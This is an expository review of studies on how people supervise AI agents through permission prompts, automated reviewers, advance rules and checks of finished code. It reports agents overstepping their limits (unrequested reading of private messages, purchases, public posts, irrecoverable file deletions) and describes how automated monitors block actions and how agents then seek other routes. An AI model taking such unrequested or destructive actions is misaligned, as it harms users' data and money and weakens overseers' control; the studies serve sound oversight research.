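Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others. For the questions about permission requests, 107 people were eligible, and they could choose several answers:

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| I read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
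| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| I look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

Most respondents said they give more attention to requests that could do more damage, in line with the p × d × L rule. Many also had fixed limits. For instance, 56.1 percent would never let an agent act with full administrator rights.

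How people supervise agents varies with the person and the task. Among respondents, 69.2 percent said they interrupt or redirect agents while the agents are working, 52.3 percent check the result at the end, and 50.5 percent set limits in advance. But 40.2 percent said they let an agent run with little active monitoring, and only 30.8 percent review changes step by step. These answers are more consistent with a shift towards checking results than with a general loss of interest in supervision.

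The interviews also contain clear accounts of habit. One person worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another, with three hours to deliver something, tested the code and shipped it without reading any of it. A deadline raises c, but the person who meets it may not be the one who has to repair the software later.

Some tools learn from a user's past approvals which actions to allow in future. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because users may approve actions out of fatigue or time pressure. A tool that makes this mistake would keep allowing actions that the user approved only because they were tired or rushed.

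In surveys like this, people probably overstate how careful they are. On a separate question, 70.1 percent said they pay close attention to permissions, although fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts, Reddit and social media, so people with strong views about agents may have been more likely to reply.

### How developers check results

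If people check an agent's results instead of its steps, the quality of those checks matters a lot. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits for agents in advance, worked out plans with them and reviewed the finished work. They rarely watched an agent run, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

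Reviewing the finished code was hard. It was unfamiliar because someone else had, in effect, written it, and there was a lot of it. When a developer asked for a correction, the agent might change other parts too, so the developer had to read everything again. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
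- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They glanced over summaries and changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The researchers describe these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and some are easy to justify. Good tests can find errors that a reader would miss, and they take less effort than reading the code. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar material is harder to defend. A developer who has never used a programming language may catch so few errors that reading the code is a waste of time. But the code could still be wrong, which is a reason to ask someone who knows the language or to do without the code.

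The same developers checked some work very closely. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would need to know exactly how it worked. But another let agents "run wild" on prototypes built only for a demonstration. Both choices make sense given the stakes. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company, and all were fairly experienced with agents, so other users may well be less selective about what they check.

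An agent can also get a correct result with a faulty method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed and then average those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the allowed range. The scientists found the fault only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

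If they had checked only the number, they would have accepted that answer, which was nearly right. The loss would have come later, if someone had used the same method on flies that were less alike. For a recurring analysis, L therefore includes future errors as well as the current one.

Reading the full record of an agent's work is seldom practical, though. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The laboratory's lead researcher used quicker checks. When an agent had to classify a fly's steps, he plotted the positions of its left and right legs, which should move alternately. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier. The plot couldn't reveal every error, however. It would still look plausible if an agent shifted every label by one video frame.

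### Reports of damage

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. User review was a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without approving them individually. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. (The categories overlap.)

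A prompt may, for example, show a short, ordinary-looking command that runs a script, but not what the script will do. Reading such prompts more carefully won't help much, so users who stop reading them lose little protection.

Of the cases with a clear outcome that caused harm or demonstrated an attack, 40 percent involved files or secrets that nobody could fully recover. Users noticed the damage at once in 83 percent of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine the timing. The share is probably lower for agents' errors in general, because people can't report damage they haven't noticed.

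The collection also can't show how dangerous auto-approve is. The 80 auto-approve cases make up 28 percent of the reports. If a similar share of all sessions used auto-approve, as Anthropic's figures suggest may be true for Claude Code, it would not be overrepresented among the failures. But the reports cover 13 tools over two years, and nobody knows how often users of each tool turned approval off.

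### After automated review became the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions in auto mode for subscribers to its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a second AI model checks actions in place of the user. It allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. If it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. Users who had set a different default kept it. Enterprise customers could still choose whether to use auto mode in August, and Anthropic promised to email their administrators before changing the default. In late October, Anthropic extended the change to most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

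The approval and bypass figures from Claude Code predate this change, so they describe a way of working that many users have since left. OpenAI's illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex gives an idea of the new one. Of these actions, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

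A user who used to see 720 requests now sees three, each much more likely to be bad. These deserve a careful look, which is easier to give three requests than 720. But the user no longer sees the 713 approved requests, and can catch a mistake among them only by noticing its effects. People who work this way supervise mainly by setting limits beforehand and inspecting results afterwards.

The change also means that careful users now have to turn prompts on, whereas impatient users used to have to turn them off. Anthropic conceded in March that for someone who carefully reviews every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression", and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users who go back to manual prompts will probably be more cautious than the average user was before August. If they refuse more requests, the approval rate for manual prompts will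 fall, even if no individual has become more careful.

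## Do people stop harmful actions when an agent asks permission?

In 2026, researchers ran three experiments in which they planted bad requests among good ones and counted refusals. The share of bad requests that people refused ranged from one in seven in one experiment to three in four in another.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

For the largest experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

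Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6 percent. In a sample this large, chance could move the figure by only about two points either way. Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, and the other numbers in this table follow from the totals:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
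|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, about 5 percent, but nearly 15 percent of the commands it blocked. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so adding a typical tester would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0 percent to 89.6 percent.

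These figures cover only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100 percent and still be useless. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or auto mode stopped in this experiment.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, they make up more of the later group, which explains some of the drop. About 83 percent of testers approved the command even early in a session, so fatigue within the session can't explain most of the approvals.

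### What the approvals can and can't show

A tester who approved the command may not have read it, or may have read it without seeing the danger. The 13.6 percent figure doesn't separate these two explanations. If every tester read the prompt, 13.6 percent of readers saw the danger. If only one in five read it, 68 percent of readers did. Failing to see the danger calls for clearer prompts or more knowledgeable reviewers, while failing to read the prompt calls for some way of getting people to look.

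The difference also affects whether the checks were worth making. In the earlier worked example, a one-minute check with this detection rate wasn't worth the dollar it cost. But a three-second glance at a prompt costs about five cents of the tester's time. With the other numbers unchanged, it prevents 54 cents of expected loss, so it is well worth making even though it misses most errors. Anthropic doesn't report how long the testers took.

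A third possibility is that some testers saw the danger and didn't care. The files weren't theirs, and they could reasonably assume that a test environment held nothing valuable. By the p × d × L rule, a tester who cares only about their own losses has almost no reason to refuse anything, while a developer whose own database is at risk has much more. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

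Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Real users had something to lose, so this answers part of the objection about stakes. But users chose their own mode, and a model did the grading. Also, if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

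The experiment is evidence that people doing paid coding work, with nothing of their own at risk, will usually approve one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. It doesn't measure how often developers approve such commands in their own projects. Anthropic used the result to justify making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Earlier research on security warnings

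Long before coding agents existed, researchers were studying why people click through security messages. Much of their work concerns habituation, which means responding less to something as it keeps recurring.

In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, people saw the same dialog box repeatedly in quick succession, and then its message changed. Only 14 percent noticed immediately. In 2014, the researchers found that showing a dialog more often cut the share who immediately noticed a change to about a third. Both results look a lot like Anthropic's, but the match may be partly luck, because noticing new text and refusing a command are different tasks.

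People's response to warnings can fade very quickly. Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015) quotes a brain-imaging study that found a dramatic drop in activity in the brain's visual processing centers the second time people saw a warning. *The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments, two of them in the field, on how habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, even when people can consciously tell the two apart. A programmer may therefore be used to dismissing similar boxes before the agent shows its first prompt.

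Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) ran the best field experiment on habituation, *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. Each weekday for three weeks, they asked students to download and rank three phone apps from an online store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were off limits, including deleting the user's photos and charging purchases to their credit card. Students had to pass a quiz on these four before starting, and the researchers told them they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps that requested them.

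The 102 students in the analysis saw about five permission warnings a day, and more than a third of these contained a forbidden permission. At first, students refused 87 percent of the forbidden requests. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55 percent, while those who saw the design keep changing refused 76 percent.

Vance and colleagues acknowledge that students may instead have reasonably concluded that the warnings were false alarms, since nothing bad ever happened to those who installed a risky app. But both groups had the same harmless experience, and the group with changing warnings remained much more careful. That group's refusals still fell by 11 points, which could be habituation or learning. The 21-point gap between the groups is harder to explain without habituation.

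Habituation in that experiment was also much milder than one would expect from Anthropic's figures. Repetition weakened students' checking, but after about 70 warnings, those whose warnings always had the same design still refused more than half of the forbidden requests, far above 5 percent. They had a short list of things to refuse, had shown they knew it, and saw the requests in plain words on their own phones.

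### Real browsers and laboratory browsers

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined records of more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. In the standard versions of the two browsers, users continued past only 7 to 23 percent of warnings about malicious software and 9 to 18 percent of those about phishing, in which a fake site tries to steal passwords. Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that hardly anyone paid attention to browser warnings.

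In earlier laboratory experiments, 55 to 80 percent of participants clicked through a Firefox warning about a site's security certificate, which is used to verify the site's identity. In the field, the rate for a similar, slightly newer warning was 33 percent. Part of this gap came from the laboratory setting. In one of the laboratory studies, 46 percent of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53 percent of all participants continued to a bank's website, but only 36 percent of those who used their own passwords did.

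Anthropic's testers were in much the same position as the laboratory participants, so developers at work probably refuse more often than the testers did, though nobody knows how much more often. Even if developers approved dangerous commands at half the testers' rate, they would still approve about 43 percent of them.

People also seem to respond to how often a warning is right. Nearly all the warnings about malicious sites were correct, and most users obeyed them. Chrome users clicked through 70 percent of certificate warnings, which often appear because a harmless site is badly configured. Users clicked through the most common certificate error more often and more quickly than the rarer ones. Akhawe and Felt think this reflects fatigue, although users may also have learned which errors were usually harmless.

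A browser shows a warning when it detects something suspicious, but an agent in manual mode asks permission for routine actions too. Users can therefore infer almost nothing about whether an action is dangerous from the fact that a prompt appeared. They have to judge from its text, usually just after reading dozens of similar prompts for harmless actions.

### An assistant that does more than it was asked

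*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an August 2026 study in which 113 Americans who worked outside the software industry supervised a simulated personal assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, each with a short, plain description such as "Read your private messages." Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond anything the user had requested, and most of these were unwanted attempts to help.

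Yan compared three ways of handling permission. One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a language model had sorted the actions beforehand, so some ran automatically and participants decided on the rest. The third group set a rule in advance (go ahead, ask first, or never do it) for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

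People who approved every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach, and those with automated review blocked 53.9 percent. With groups this small, that difference could easily be chance. People who set rules blocked only about 40 percent. After Yan adjusted for differences such as the order of the actions, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points. The gap between rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

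The model in the second group identified all seven overreach actions and sent them to the participant, along with three necessary actions. Participants approved 46 percent of the overreach actions. Overreach made up 70 percent of the requests they saw, compared with 39 percent for people who reviewed everything, but the second group blocked no more of it. Removing harmless prompts saves time, but in this short session it did not make people stricter with the remaining prompts.

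If the model had blocked those ten actions itself, no overreach would have occurred. But the assistant also would not have booked the ride to the airport, moved a promotional email to the trash or deleted a duplicate file, all of which the user wanted.

### Why "ask me first" stopped so little

The group that wrote rules had a way to stop overreach without reading any prompts, and mostly didn't use it. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "go ahead". The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them, or 67 percent. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under a "go ahead" rule. The table shows how often people in each group approved an overreach action when the assistant asked:

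| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automated review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
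| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column leaves out people who had chosen "never" for that kind of action, who were presumably the most likely to refuse. Leaving them out raises the percentages, but it can't explain the whole difference, because the group that set rules still blocked less overreach when the automatic blocks are included. People in this group didn't rush, since they spent about nine seconds on each prompt, slightly longer than people who had to approve every action. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the reason can't be determined from Yan's data.

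Choosing "ask" was sensible given what participants knew. Three of the four categories contained both necessary actions and overreach, so "never" would have stopped some useful work. In the fourth, private information, every action was overreach, but participants couldn't have known that when they set their rules. For that category, 23 of 35 chose "ask".

Many of the approvals may not have been mistakes either. A call to confirm a flight does little harm, and a traveller may be glad to have insurance for 12 dollars. Approvals of actions that people had earlier rejected are more worrying. Before the simulated day began, participants sorted several similar actions into those an assistant should do automatically, ask about or never do. In the group with rules, 56 prompts concerned an overreach action that the participant had marked "never", and participants approved 24 of them. They may have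 changed their minds once they saw the details, or overlooked a limit they still wanted.

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58.9 percent of software practitioners said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. The survey and Yan's study involved different people and different questions, but Yan's results suggest that people may not always keep to such limits when an agent makes a specific, helpful-sounding request.

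Yan's three groups had only 34, 44 and 35 members. Assignment was only partly random because the group with rules turned out to be small, so Yan recruited more people and put them all in it. The result was similar among the participants who joined before that, with rules blocking 25 points less overreach than approval of every action, but only 16 of those participants had rules. Like Anthropic's study, Yan's is also weaker because participants had no real money or messages at stake.

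### Why the refusal rates are so far apart

Yan's participants refused about 60 percent of bad requests when asked to approve every action, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 percent. The harmfulness of the requests can't explain the gap, since people refused the less harmful ones more often. Other differences between the experiments probably matter more.

In Yan's experiment, seven in 18 requests were bad. Anthropic planted only one bad request per session, and some testers had approved more than 50 requests before it appeared. Anyone who estimated p from experience would have been far more suspicious of Yan's assistant. The number of prompts probably also contributed, but the testers' refusal rate early in a session was already only 17 percent, far below 60 percent.

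Yan's participants also had only supervision to do, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done and the prompts interrupted it. People in the early flight simulator experiments missed more failures when they had other tasks. Yan's participants had also just answered questions about whether an assistant should do things "you didn't ask for", which made it fairly clear what to look for.

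The wording of the requests must have helped too. Anyone can understand a request to read their private messages, but a shell command may mean little even to someone who writes code, as in some of the cases Zhong and colleagues collected. Expertise should make commands easier to judge, but it doesn't necessarily make people more cautious. Akhawe and Felt found that Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 35 percent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9 percent for Windows users.

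The information in the prompt is the only one of these factors that researchers have tested separately. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one, the agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor, but the file contained raw invoice data that the user had said not to share.

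Volunteers refused 45 percent of the unsafe requests when the prompt gave only a short description of the action. They refused 57 percent when it also gave the action's exact details, and 67.5 percent when it added the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. A fourth version organised the same facts around the action's consequences. Volunteers refused 76 percent with that version, though the improvement over the third could be due to chance.

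| Experiment | Bad requests as a share of those shown | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Yan, automated review | 70% | 54% | 11% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, instructions and log | 50% | 67.5% | 12.5% |

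Better information clearly helps, but it probably explains only part of the gap. Even with the short description, Hossain's volunteers refused bad requests at more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The volunteers, like Yan's participants, had nothing else to do and saw bad requests all the time.

Fuller prompts also take longer to read. The typical decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 39 seconds with the instructions and log. When half of all requests are unsafe, people spend a little over three extra minutes reading for each additional unsafe action they stop. If one request in 500 were unsafe and people stayed just as alert, they would spend nearly 14 extra hours reading and refuse about 90 more good requests for each additional unsafe action they stopped. At a dollar a minute, the reading alone would cost more than 800 dollars. That would be worth paying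 to stop an action that would wipe a company's customer database, but not one that would buy a 25-dollar lounge pass.

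## When people check an agent's work, what do they miss?

Someone who reviews an agent's finished work can get much more information than someone who answers a permission prompt. They can read the code, run it on their own examples, compare it with the instructions and question the agent. Many users already rely mainly on such reviews. These reviews work only if they catch silent defects, which are errors that no warning or supplied check reveals.

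### Six programming tasks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded people reviewing an agent's code in enough detail to see where their checks went wrong. Thirty-six people who knew at least the basics of the programming language Python completed six short tasks with a coding agent. Each task called for one function, such as one that calculates a member's total from charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent wrote its code directly into the file, and participants could then read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it.

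Participants had to get the code to pass a set of tests, whose contents they couldn't see, before moving on. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee the code met every requirement.

The researchers decided in advance what the agent would produce. In each of two rounds, every participant received one correct piece of code, one with a silent defect, and one that failed the tests and came with a comment pointing out the problem. The order varied between participants. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had actually performed.

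Participants readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. Their success depended heavily on the defect:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
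| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first-listed reading, not the latest one | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Attendance | Leaves members out of the second class they attend | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Conflicts | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

Nearly everyone missed one defect, which was a single extra character. The code was supposed to merge classes whose times overlapped, but it tested whether the next class started "at or before" the end of the current one, rather than "before" it. As a result, it merged a class ending at ten with another starting at ten. With different defects, the overall figure of 39 percent could easily have been much higher or lower.

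### Where the checks went wrong

In 65 of the 71 tasks (92 percent), participants did at least one check beyond the required tests. But many of these extra checks could not have exposed the defect.

In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds. A participant who reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its code would probably not discover this. Testing a cancelled charge would be reasonable, but it would not expose the defect because the code handled cancellations correctly. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the code would return the full charge instead of zero. The participant would then have to notice that the total was wrong and correct the code.

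Dissanayake and colleagues traced every task through these stages. In 40 tasks, participants checked a risk that arose from the task's requirements. In 35 of those, the check produced evidence of the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed another two defects without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28. The other 43 attempts ended at these points:

| How far the participant got | Defects left unfixed |
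|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made extra checks, but none aimed at a relevant risk | 23 |
| Checked a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

More than half the failures came from generic checks, and only six came from making no extra check. Participants mainly struggled to work out what could be wrong with code that appeared to work. Those who produced the right evidence usually understood it.

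In interviews afterwards, one participant who ran the tests said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Another had mostly copied the instructions to the agent and told it to handle unusual cases. A third noticed that the supplied example never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, tried that case, and found the defect. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also took passing tests as proof that code was correct, so the habit occurs outside laboratory tasks too.

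Asking the agent to write tests can help, since it may include cases that the user wouldn't think of. But an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may repeat the mistake in its tests. The user still has to know which requirements the tests cover.

Skill in Python helped people find silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent of them, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though these percentages are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, perhaps because people can learn to instruct an agent without learning how a comparison between two times can go wrong.

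### How sure reviewers were

People who missed a silent defect usually thought their code was right. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79 percent), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 among those who fixed the defect and 4.12 among those who didn't. After seeing their results, participants were hardly less confident in the second round.

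A manager therefore couldn't find the faulty code by asking reviewers how sure they were. Asking how thoroughly they had checked would have been a little more useful. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the task they got right. But finding a defect gives people a reason to feel thorough, which may explain some of the difference. A manager also couldn't use the ratings to tell which of two people had checked more carefully, because people used the scale differently.

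The time participants spent on a task is also hard to interpret. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't, but some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. More time didn't guarantee success either. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the class-merging task, which one person in 12 got right, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, which nine in 12 got right.

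The researchers also recorded typing, cursor movements, gaze and heart rate. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62 percent of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it. Gaze and heart rate did not reliably predict whether participants would succeed. A tool that rated reviewers by how much they typed could therefore favour those who miss defects.

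### Better checks in the second round

In the first round, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects, or 27.8 percent. In the second, they fixed 18 of 35, or 51.4 percent. They didn't check more often, since they made extra checks in about 92 percent of the first-round tasks and 91 percent of the second-round ones. More of their checks led somewhere:

| Share of silent-defect tasks | First round | Second round |
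|---|---|---|
| Any extra check | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Check aimed at a relevant risk | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Evidence of the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Defect recognised | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Defect fixed | 27.8% | 51.4% |

After adjusting for the task, the gains in recognising and fixing defects were statistically reliable, but the gains in aiming checks and producing evidence were not. In the first round, participants overlooked the defect in four of the 15 cases where they had produced evidence of it. In the second round, they overlooked it in one of 20 such cases.

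Between the rounds, participants learned which of their solutions had failed. One said this made them suspect "a trap in the questions" and check more thoroughly. Others may have got used to the tasks and the software. No group did both rounds without seeing results, so the experiment can't separate the effects of feedback and practice.

The feedback was also far better than most developers receive, since participants learned within minutes about defects in code that they had just approved.

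### After a visible failure

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled an AI system citing an article that didn't exist. That "snapped me out of it," the user said, and led them to check more. The experiment could show how long such an effect lasts.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9 percent) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure prompted people to look more closely and that a single success was enough to make them stop.

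The evidence for such a rapid change is thin, because only six people had a correct task in between. The results also don't fit the simple explanation that a visible failure makes people more careful for a while and the effect then fades. Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed it about 39 percent of the time. If the effect simply faded, success after a failure should rise above that level and then return to it. It rose to 50 percent but then fell to 9 percent.

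A success right after a failure might be unusually reassuring because it suggests that the agent has recovered. It's also possible that those six people were weaker programmers or had harder tasks. The difference remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, but that adjustment couldn't account for how the people themselves differed. A larger experiment would have to vary the gap between the failure and the defect.

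### What draws attention

The tests in this experiment produced a clear result in a fixed place, while nothing on the screen pointed to the case of two classes that met at ten o'clock. Researchers who study pilots have a model of how such differences guide attention, called SEEV after its four parts: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into NASA software that simulates pilots and other operators. The software scores each place where a person might look:

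attraction = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V

The capital letters are properties of the place, and the small letters are the weights that each property carries.

- Salience (S) depends on the event there. A flashing warning has more of it than a display that changes without getting brighter.
- Effort (EF) is the work of looking there. In this software it grows with the angle between that place and where the person is looking now.
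- Expectancy (EX) is how often something new happens there. In turbulence, pilots watch the horizon indicator closely because it keeps moving.
- Value (V) is the importance of the tasks that the place serves, multiplied by its relevance to each.

In one of their examples, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8, and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The main flight display is relevant only to the second task, and its value is 0.08.

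Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) pooled 35 flight-simulator studies in *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* and extended SEEV to predict whether pilots would notice rare events. Pilots missed 50 percent of events outside the window that came as a complete surprise, but only 23 percent when they had some reason to expect trouble, such as an earlier failure in a different system. They missed 55 percent of the surprising events when a cockpit display drew the route as a tunnel to fly through, compared with 26 percent without it. The tunnel seems to have drawn their attention away from the view outside.

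The model's predictions correlated at 0.72 with the miss rates that Wickens and colleagues found. That is encouraging, but the comparison covered only six miss rates, and the researchers had picked conditions with plenty of data and strong effects.

SEEV's expectancy resembles p in the p × d × L rule, its value resembles L, and its effort resembles c. Salience has no counterpart, because an ideal overseer would attend to something bright or prominent only if its prominence made an error there more likely or easier to find. SEEV also has no term for d, so a person who follows the model may keep returning to a place where they will never find the error.

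Some invented scores show how this might work in a code review, with every weight set to one:

| Where the reviewer might look | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| The agent's summary | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| How the code treats back-to-back classes | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The reviewer considers the back-to-back classes the most important of the three but looks at them last. Test results are easy to see, take no effort to read and change often. A fluent summary is almost as convenient. To think of back-to-back classes, the reviewer has to reread the requirements and imagine a case nobody has mentioned.

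SEEV describes how pilots' eyes move around a cockpit, and these experiments on AI agents did not test it, so the comparison is only an analogy. If anything, it understates the problem, because an assumption that an agent never wrote down does not appear on the screen, whereas an instrument that a pilot neglects is still on the panel.

### Sensible steps and wrong answers

Unstated assumptions caused much of the trouble people had checking a web-browsing agent's work in three small studies. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the studies, which used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that records its steps in a trace with explanations and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

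In one study, participants had an agent do several tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed.

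Someone could read such a trace and find nothing odd. The agent visits a website, finds some prices and does the arithmetic. The error lies in a choice the agent made without drawing attention to it.

In the next study, the researchers replaced the long trace with three kinds of handmade summary. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the specification.

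Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. But participants' reasons suggest that the summaries mattered too. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little besides the process. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct."

The specification also took longer to use than the other two, about 525 seconds per task compared with 390. Some participants had trouble relating it to what the agent had done and went back to the full trace.

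### Faster and surer, but no more accurate

The last of these studies tested a new display that combined the specification with the full trace. Participants could click a requirement to go straight to the relevant text or screenshot. Each judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
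| Time taken when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy improved by two judgements out of 48 with the new display because participants rejected fewer correct answers. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that they rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display.

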